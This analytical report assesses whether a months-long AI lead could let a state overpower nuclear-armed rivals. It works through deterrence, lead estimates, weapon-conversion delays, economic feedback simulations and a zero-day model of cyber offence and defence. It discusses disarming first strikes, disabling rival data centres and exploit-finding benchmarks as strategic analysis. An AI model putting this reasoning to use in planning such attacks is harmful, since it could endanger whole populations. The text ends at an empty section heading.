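# Could a short lead in frontier AI give a decisive military advantage?

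## The question and the concepts it needs

A decisive military advantage is the ability to impose one's will on a rival by force without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Since 2024, several AI researchers, company heads and strategists have argued that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain such an advantage over every other state, including nuclear powers. They argue that a lead of a year, or even a few months, might be enough. Others, including political scientists who study nuclear deterrence, think this claim is badly overstated. The debate is mostly about the United States and China.

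Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks; superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Authors draw the line in different places, and some use "AGI" for both. A state's lead is how far ahead its best AI is of a rival's, measured in calendar time. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. The boldest versions of the claim that a short lead could be decisive concern superintelligence, so they apply to a state that is a year ahead in AGI only if AGI soon helps it build superintelligence.

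### The claim at full strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known statement of the claim in 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat that sentence as the premise of the whole case for racing. Aschenbrenner expected vast numbers of automated scientists to compress decades of military research into a few years, leaving rivals with equipment from an earlier era. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large, dug-in Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that if AI began to speed up AI research, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

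Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports only the part of the claim about conventional armies. For the nuclear part, Aschenbrenner argued separately that better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He offered these as plausible extrapolations and published no engineering analysis.

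In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned of a "strategic monopoly" on power. They wrote that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ...", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

RAND, an American policy research organisation, prefers the term "wonder weapon". Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce one and so give its owner a large first-mover advantage. His example was a capability so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the victim could not strike back by cyber means. This is narrower than Aschenbrenner's claim, because a state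 that has lost its cyber capability may still have its missiles. Mitre also listed a slower route to power, in which militaries adopt AGI at scale. For that route, he thought skill at adoption had historically mattered more than being first.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a more hedged version. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that he was "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against a state with powerful AI. Such AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He acknowledged that none of this may prove feasible, but argued that the stakes were too high to gamble. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it includes no estimate of how likely the danger is.

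### How much advantage is decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the older and more demanding term, decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this level depends on circumstances, because a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It also says that dominating a rival may be much harder than being able to destroy it. Nuclear powers can already destroy one another, for example, but none of them can dictate terms to the others.

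Readers of Bostrom's book applied the concept to historical cases in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires; others answered that disease and large numbers of local rebels had contributed greatly to the conquests. The same participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. No one can settle such a counterfactual, but the exchange illustrates that even a terrifying new weapon that nobody else has is not decisive while its owner has few of them and the enemy can recover.

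How much the winner loses also matters. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which leaves a state with a negligible chance of failing to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it get its way with negligible losses. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could still lose cities. Decisive military advantage, as defined above, falls between the two because the winner may suffer losses, but none that its leaders would consider unacceptable.

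The most important distinction for this report is the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw between "subnuclear dominance" and strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance can beat its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war, but their nuclear deterrents still constrain it. A state with a strategic monopoly is no longer constrained by those deterrents. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give the clearest picture of subnuclear dominance in practice. They suggest that an AGI superpower could win proxy wars at will, and that an America that had lost the race would probably be unable to threaten nuclear war credibly over, say, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. World politics could therefore change greatly without any state gaining a decisive military advantage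 over another nuclear power. Evidence that AI wins battles or breaks into networks is first of all evidence for subnuclear dominance, and further argument is needed before it supports strategic monopoly.

### What a nuclear deterrent consists of

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. Deterrence by denial makes the action look likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment makes the penalty afterwards look too high. Karl Mueller applies this distinction to AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In his account, a state that hardens and hides its data centres is practising denial, and one that threatens to retaliate for their destruction is relying on punishment. Nuclear deterrence between great powers relies overwhelmingly on punishment, because no state has a reliable defence against a large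 missile force.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with devastating nuclear retaliation. Without this capability, an enemy could remove the threat of retaliation by attacking first. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described to 80,000 Hours how states secure it. The United States spreads its weapons across a "triad" of long-range land-based missiles, missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, and bombers. Concrete silos protect the land-based missiles, submarines hide in the ocean, and bombers can disperse or take off. Russia and China also move some of their land-based missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

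A disarming strike, also called a counterforce first strike or "splendid first strike", is an attack meant to destroy all these weapons before their owner can use them. It has to be nearly perfect, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. According to Lalwani, an attacker could also defeat a second strike by cutting the networks through which leaders order a launch, or by building missile defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles.

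James Fearon, a political scientist, explains in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a nuclear-armed state can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so the size of armies and economies matters much less than it once did. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a state that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely invade North Korea.

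The offence-defence balance is how hard and costly attack is relative to defence, and it can differ between kinds of fighting. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would generally favour defenders on land, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. He is less sure about cyber operations. If one side alone could remove every enemy intrusion from its systems and at the same time disable the enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

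### Two conditions and five steps

Katzke and Futerman reduce the claim to two conditions. First, superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. Advantage is relative, so if the improvement is gradual, rivals can start their own projects and keep up. Second, superintelligence must be able to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument, without arguing that either holds, and try to show that a race would then be self-defeating, since a state that believed its rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence would have strong reason to attack first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested something close to the first condition in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, where he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed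 fast and took most of the world by surprise.

The two conditions describe the state of the world that the claim requires. To test the claim it helps to spell out the events that would have to occur:

1. The leading state turns its lead in AI into weapons that its forces can actually use.
2. These weapons disable the rival's compute or its long-range weapons.
3. The rival cannot rebuild what it has lost before the attacker has exploited the loss.
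4. Any retaliation that the rival can still carry out is bearable.
5. The rival does not act first, for instance by sabotaging the AI project before the weapons exist.

The list includes rebuilding because some attacks have only temporary effects. Fearon observes that a cyberattack on nuclear command links would disable them only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

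All five steps must happen, and people tend to overestimate the chance of that when each step sounds likely. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 70 per cent, the chance of all five is about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each it is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent. If the steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 87 per cent before all five together are more likely than not. A single unlikely step also makes the whole unlikely. With four steps at 90 per cent and one at 10 per cent, the total is below 7 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

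Delaney does a sum of this kind for a related question, whether threats of sabotage would hold back an American bid for superintelligence. He gives his three premises 70, 60 and 60 per cent and arrives at roughly 25. His later figures are conditional, meaning that each is his estimate on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. That is the right way to do it. The chance of all five steps is exactly

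P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4),

and this holds whether or not the steps are independent. The mistake is to judge each step on its own and then multiply.

### Why the steps are not independent

The size of the gap between the two sides' AI affects nearly every step. Calendar time is only a proxy for that gap. Delaney notes that there is no threshold a state could win by crossing a week early, and that a rival whose AI stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its power. If AI research accelerates so sharply that a year's lead becomes an enormous gap, the leader is more likely to get new weapons and to disable its target with them, and the target is less likely to recover. Gradual progress has the opposite effects.

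The chance that all five steps happen can depend heavily on how they are related. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95 per cent chance if it is fast and a 45 per cent chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 70 per cent chance overall. If the steps were fully independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 per cent. If they are independent only once the speed of progress is fixed, it is about 40 per cent, nearly all of it from the fast case. If we knew only that each step had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. Much of the disagreement over the claim is therefore likely to be about the speed of AI progress, even when people are discussing a specific military topic such as submarines.

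Other steps depend on which target the attacker chooses. Destroying the rival's nuclear forces nearly ensures that any retaliation will be bearable. If the attacker destroys only data centres, the nuclear forces remain intact, and the attacker is betting that the rival's leaders will choose not to use them.

A larger lead can make it harder to meet the condition that the rival does not act first. A large, visible lead gives the rival a stronger motive to interfere, and the rival has more time to do so if the leader is slow to build weapons. Delaney expects a very fast takeoff to catch China unprepared and a very slow one to leave the United States with no decisive advantage; in between, over months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A rival might not notice, however. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that American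 aircraft could detect the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, whereas a rival's AI progress is much harder to gauge, as the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek showed.

### The main camps

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, though they acknowledge that many people hold views from more than one. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become just as powerful but think its makers would lose control of it, so no state would win. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one state weapons that prevail over all others.

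Writers also disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would survive very capable AI, and about what to do about the race. Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy take the prospect of such AI seriously and still expect deterrence to survive, though Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff could change that. Goldstein and Salib consider the question of deterrence open, and more important than who builds AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the danger of a strategic monopoly is real enough that states will threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Katzke and Futerman would rather have the rivals agree not to build superintelligence and verify that neither side is building it.

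## How a year's lead in AI could become a lead in weapons

The first of the five steps requires the leading state to turn its lead in AI into weapons. That lead is probably shorter than a year at present. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

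The US government's estimate is similar. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, tested the strongest Chinese model it had yet seen on nine benchmarks. It judged the model about eight months behind, performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the model looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, though a US agency is hardly neutral.

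Estimates of the American lead diverged further in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model came third on a composite of nine tests, close behind the two leading American models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) cites analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

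Some of this spread comes from the choice of measure. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. But percentage gaps shrink automatically as both models approach full marks. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek's model by 96 per cent to 90 on a well-known set of science questions, but by 78 to 44 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

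The gap between countries is also different from the gap between open and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) private. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The leading open models in these comparisons are mostly Chinese, so the two gaps overlap. They could diverge if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, or if an American company released the weights of a stronger one. China would benefit from such an American release too, because any state can run an open model. A state's lag in usable models therefore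 can't exceed the open-model gap on the same tests.

All these comparisons concern released models. Either country may have better ones in its laboratories, and the military balance would depend on those too.

### Turning months into multiples

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months. A constant lag of 12 months is then three doublings, or a factor of 8. If the measure doubles every 89 days, 12 months is about 4.1 doublings, or a factor of about 17. In general, the factor is

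2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), uses a slower rate from Eth and Davidson (2025), who estimate that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. The table compares the three rates.

| Constant lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
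| 4 months | 1.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 17 |

These ratios depend on what is measured, and other measures of the same lag give quite different numbers. On Epoch's index, the frontier rises by a fixed 14 points a year, so a 12-month lag is a difference of 14 points, which doesn't imply any ratio. CAISI's scale measures the odds of solving a task, which roughly triple with every 200 points. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, so its odds are about 12 times as good. It would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about 99 per cent of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves 90 per cent of the time. A user might barely notice the second difference.

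A lead in AI translates even less directly into military power. A state whose AI can complete tasks eight times as long does not have eight times as many missiles, or missiles eight times as good. The extra capability helps a great deal if it carries the state past a threshold, such as from almost finding a submarine to reliably finding it, but otherwise it may change very little on the battlefield.

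### If AI begins to speed up AI research

Most people who think a lead could be decisive expect progress to become much faster once AI can do AI research. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes one guess that fully automating this research would bring three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. The quoted writer puts the chance of much larger accelerations at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

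The effect of this speedup on an eight-month lag depends on whether the follower speeds up at the same time. Suppose the United States automates its research first and China does so eight months later, without learning anything from the American work in the meantime. In those eight months, the United States makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 to 40 months at the old rate. China is still eight months behind in time, but the gap in capability is three to five times as large as before.

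If both countries speed up together, perhaps because they use the same published methods, China can make up the missing eight months' worth of progress three to five times faster, and its lag falls to between seven and twelve weeks. So the same acceleration can multiply the lead or shrink it, depending largely on whether the leader can keep the means of acceleration to itself.

The evidence so far does not settle whether AI research is compounding in this way. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace jumped to 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this ability. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should eventually bend upwards. But a straight line is also compatible with AI doing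 a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder. Index points also have no natural unit, so steady growth in points can accompany repeated doubling in another measure, such as the length of tasks AI can complete.

### What earlier technology gaps can tell us

In the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as a comparison, the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years. For a one-year lead in AI to be worth as much, military technology would have to advance 20 to 30 times as fast as it did then. With an eight-month lead, it would have to be 30 to 45 times as fast. Three to five years of progress in one year is far slower than that. It is also a guess about AI research, which mostly takes place on computers, while weapons have to work in the physical world.

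The coalition in 1991 also had large numbers of advanced weapons and other equipment in service, with crews who had trained on them for years, whereas a state with a one-year lead in AI might have only designs. Even a large advantage in equipment does not always bring political success. When American forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the heavier weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war that had ended in 1989. The United States took the cities within weeks, but after 20 years it withdrew and the Taliban returned to power.

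Sytsma cites a more general historical argument, made in 2019 by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939, for example, would have beaten the combined world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, those 30 years shrink to between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

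Kokotajlo argued that one project could keep such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. It would use all the discoveries that others published and keep its own secret. AI would speed up research much more than spying and leaks, because people would still do the spying and leaking. Investors or a government could fund the project through years without profit. He put the chance at 30 per cent or more that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, even if progress were gradual.

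Critics first challenged the historical premise. They argued that the Germany of 1939 lacked the fuel and munitions reserves for a long war and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have either conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed or reorganised within a year or two and then won. A different objection is harder to answer for AI. A country 30 years ahead in everything is far stronger than a present-day country with one company 30 years ahead, because the second country still has today's ports, power stations, shipyards and army.

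Critics also doubted that a project would benefit from hoarding its inventions. In an extremely fast-growing economy, a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with those that sold their inventions and reinvested the money. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the booming economy to fund the secret project. This is a good reply for a contest between the United States and China, since both governments could do that.

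Kokotajlo later said the argument contained a serious mistake and recommended against republishing it. A reviewer agreed that the correction changed the conclusion considerably but thought the central claim survived. Even if it does, the conversion from 30 years to a few months is fragile, because it assumes the leader keeps its lead in calendar time while the pace of progress multiplies. If the follower speeds up too, a lead of a year's worth of unpublished discoveries soon shrinks to a few weeks.

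### From a better model to a weapon in service

A hypothetical weapon takes ten years to develop and introduce. Research and design take four years, and building prototypes, testing them, setting up production and training the troops take the other six. If AI makes research and design a hundred times faster but leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls to just over six years. The parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can become, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

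Several of these parts involve waiting. Engineers can simulate whether a component will survive a thousand hours of vibration, but they eventually have to test a real one. If a missile fails a flight test, they have to change it and test it again. According to industry figures collected by Sytsma, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre takes 15 months to five and a half years. A state that began building a chip factory on the day it gained a one-year lead would still be building it when its rival reached the same level of AI.

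Robots could eventually shorten construction, but they are now much less capable than chatbots. In its summary of the Stanford report, Caixin Global cites a 12 per cent success rate for robots as an example of how AI lags in real-world tasks.

Institutions would also slow the move from an AI lead to a lead in weapons. Legislatures have to vote on budgets, procurement officials have to write contracts, and commanders have to work out what a new weapon is for and change their plans and training to suit it. This is why Mitre thought that skill at adoption had often mattered more than being first. Even consumers, who need nobody's permission, took about four years to go from 10 to 50 per cent ownership of smartphones, the case on which Sytsma bases his estimate of how fast AI might spread. A government that felt itself in mortal danger would shorten or skip many of these steps. But it would also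 have reason to be careful with an untested weapon meant for use against a nuclear power, because a failure could lead to the destruction of its cities.

Software avoids most of these delays. An update can improve a drone, a radar or a missile already in service, and a cyber weapon needs almost no manufacturing. A short lead is therefore most likely to matter in software. Cheaper missiles and interceptors change the balance only after factories have made large numbers of them.

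Delay alone does not cancel a lead. If both states need five years to bring a weapon into service and one of them starts a year earlier, it also finishes a year earlier. The period in which it alone has the weapon is

lead in AI + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time.

With an eight-month lead and a conversion time of 60 months, the leader has no window if the follower needs only 52 months. A rival that takes about 13 per cent less time can thus cancel out the whole American lead in AI. China might be such a rival. Caixin Global's digest puts the United States ahead in models and private investment, and China ahead in robots. But if the leader's AI shortens only the leader's conversion time, the window becomes longer than the lead.

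The window also opens when the leading country has only its first few weapons. If a factory delivers the planned force at a steady rate over three years, the country has a third of it when a one-year window closes. To strike before then, it would have to attack with less than a third of the force or use a weapon that works in small numbers. In either case, it would have to trust weapons with which it had less than a year's experience.

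### Why genius and speed have limits in war

Intelligence helps in war, but it cannot supply information that nobody has collected. A sufficiently clever side therefore may not be able to simply outthink its enemy, although Aschenbrenner's picture of vast numbers of automated scientists suggests it would. A brilliant planner who does not know where a submarine is can only estimate its position. Much also depends on what the enemy's leaders will decide under pressure, which they may not know themselves.

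Faster decisions face similar obstacles. An AI commander that chooses a plan in a second still has to wait for ships to cross an ocean and for aircraft to refuel. Quick decisions are most valuable where the fighting is quick, as in air defence or computer networks. If the sensors are wrong, though, a faster side will also make mistakes sooner. In a long war, an opponent can refuse battle, disperse and wait, and the faster side may run out of the ammunition it needs to carry out its plans.

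The best answer from those who think a short lead could be decisive is that a superintelligence would choose the kind of fighting in which these limits matter least. It would avoid a long campaign and secretly prepare one quick strike against something the enemy's whole defence depends on. This answer is coherent, but it means that general superiority in thinking is not enough. The enemy must also have such a weak point, and the leader must be able to reach it in time.

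### How the follower catches up

The follower can skip much of the leader's work, most dramatically by stealing the model weights. It then has the trained model without doing the research and training that produced it. It still needs chips to run the model, and more chips to run more copies, so theft can end a lead in models overnight while leaving a lead in compute intact.

In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require breaking into the rival's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing this through hundreds of fraudulent accounts and 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, according to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026). PJ Media is a strongly partisan American site, and the accusation is Anthropic's own.

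Distilled models may inherit only some of the original's abilities. The Decoder suggests in its headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does badly on cyber exploits. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against such work, so a follower copying them gets few useful answers to train on. If so, distillation would help a follower least with the skills that matter most for weapons. A leader could also stop distillation altogether by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

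Rivals also catch up through published papers, employees who change jobs and open models. This diffusion is hard to stop. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its new machines in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs and expertise.

Kokotajlo replied that leaks happen at human speed. If research becomes ten times faster but recruiting a spy and getting documents out still takes six months, the documents will arrive behind by what used to be five years of research. Stolen secrets also take time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to build its own.

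The argument that stolen secrets take time to use is stronger for know-how than for model weights. Soviet spies obtained drawings of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. A stolen AI model works as soon as it runs on suitable chips. It could also help the thieves understand whatever else they stole, which may shorten the time they need to use it. The leader's security therefore matters at least as much as its speed, and one successful theft late in the race could undo most of a lead in models.

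### Whether a lead can grow by itself

A lead might also last because it makes the leader richer. According to Sytsma's summary, Davidson (2025) stresses that a country whose economy grew faster than others could become dominant in practice through economic size alone. It would outproduce the rest of the world and could then afford almost any weapon.

For the ratio of American to Chinese output to keep rising, the two economies have to grow at different rates. If China repeats America's growth exactly one year later, it stays one year's growth behind. The ratio is then 1.3 if both economies grow by 30 per cent a year, and 2 if both double every year. It keeps rising only if growth keeps accelerating or the lag gets longer.

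Sytsma models when that would happen. He assumes two economies in which AGI can do all human work and is safe and reliable enough to use everywhere. Let x be the gap between them in the quality of AI and z the gap in how widely they deploy it, both on a logarithmic scale on which zero means parity. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

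dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The number λx describes what a gap in quality does by itself. A negative value means that the follower catches up through imitation: at −0.14, half the gap disappears in five years. A positive value means that better AI helps to build still better AI, so the gap feeds on itself. Likewise, λz describes how a gap in deployment closes. The other two numbers link the gaps, with β for how much developers learn from wide use of their AI and ρ for how much better AI encourages wider use. Both gaps close over time only if

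λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ.

The second condition matters because a strong loop between quality and use can make the lead grow even when imitation would narrow each gap on its own. Scarce hardware slows the loop, but it can also protect the leader if it spends its extra income on more hardware.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. The lower and upper figures in the table come from these two assumptions about investment.

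| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs the lead grows, but so slowly that the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. The length of the head start has almost no effect on whether the gap closes, but mainly affects how large a growing gap becomes. In this model, a year's lead over a rival matters less than whether AI progress feeds on itself (λx > 0), which it did in 96 per cent of the runs that ended with a hundredfold gap.

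These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the draws were positive, and every positive value makes the lead grow. He got the upper limit by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He chose the last two fractions largely for simplicity. He let β and ρ range from zero to one because there is no evidence about either. If each is one third, their product exceeds the largest value that λx·λz can take when both are negative, so the gap grows whenever hardware is plentiful. Someone who thought strong feedback unlikely would choose narrower ranges and find convergence much more often.

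The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Once the leader had become five times richer, Sytsma let the follower's side respond, for instance with tight controls on chips and their supply chains. The strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

Even in cases where progress was self-reinforcing, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times richer, which would give a rival years to watch, steal, build and threaten. Sytsma adds that such economic dominance does not imply the power to compel others by force, which fits Fearon's point about North Korea.

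## Cyberattack and the balance between attackers and defenders

A state could turn a short lead in AI into cyberweapons sooner than into missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "superweapons" that AI might make possible, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a state's critical infrastructure. It classes this weapon as subnuclear because the victim would still have its nuclear deterrent. To help produce a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a cyberattack would have to disable the compute that the rival's AI depends on, or solve the separate and harder problem of reaching its nuclear forces.

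### What a disabling attack must achieve

The attacker needs access to the computers that matter, some of which may have no connection to the internet. Once inside, it must produce the intended effect, which is usually harder than getting in. Someone who can read a power company's email can't necessarily switch off its power stations. The attack must hit enough targets at about the same time, because the first failures will put everyone else on alert. The effects must also last long enough for the attacker to exploit them.

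Defenders may detect an intruder before the attack begins. They can also patch the software to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, disconnect the affected machines, and restore erased or corrupted data from backups. A large organisation may need weeks to recover, but it does not have to replace any chips if its hardware is intact.

Disabling many targets at the same time is particularly hard. Suppose a rival has 20 important data centres and an attack on each has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling all 20 is only 12 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance at each site. Shared software can make the task much easier because one flaw may give access to every site at once, although a single patch may also fix that flaw everywhere.

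### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Scholars have long disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes scholarly opinion as leaning towards attackers, but without a consensus. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when both sides invest more, which is a more useful question for thinking about AI.

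Their model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. A system has N flaws. Over some period the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

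If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, because on average the defender will have found one of the attacker's ten. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls to nine. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half.

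To apply the same formula when one side has better AI, suppose the attacker finds eight times as many flaws as the defender, up to the maximum of 100. The factor of eight is the earlier ratio for a 12-month lag and a four-month doubling time, though it may not apply to finding flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Zero-days if the attacker finds eight times as many |
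|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 38 |
| 10 | 9 | 72 |
| 25 | 19 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |

In this model, a lead in AI gives the attacker a large advantage while the defender's tools are poor, but almost none once those tools find nearly every flaw. The defender needs AI good enough to find and fix nearly all the flaws in its own systems, even if the attacker's AI is better. An attacker could still do a lot of damage with ten remaining zero-days.

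Much depends on the assumption that both sides search at random. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender would benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. That is right when the tools are similar, but unequal AI could reverse it. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the better AI may find every flaw that the weaker one finds, plus harder ones that the weaker one can't. The weaker side could then patch every flaw it finds without fixing any that its enemy plans to use.

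Recent tests suggest that difficulty does matter in this way. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that, in tests it ran with OpenAI, the new model found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed. The gap can be as large at the later stage of turning a known flaw into a working attack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave models 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in an average of 20 cases, while China's Kimi K3 did so in none.

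Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that developers add no new flaws during the period, although in reality developers add them constantly. The two researchers think AI would decisively favour defenders if it let them find a large majority of flaws faster than developers created new ones.

### Skill, organisation and the time it takes to patch

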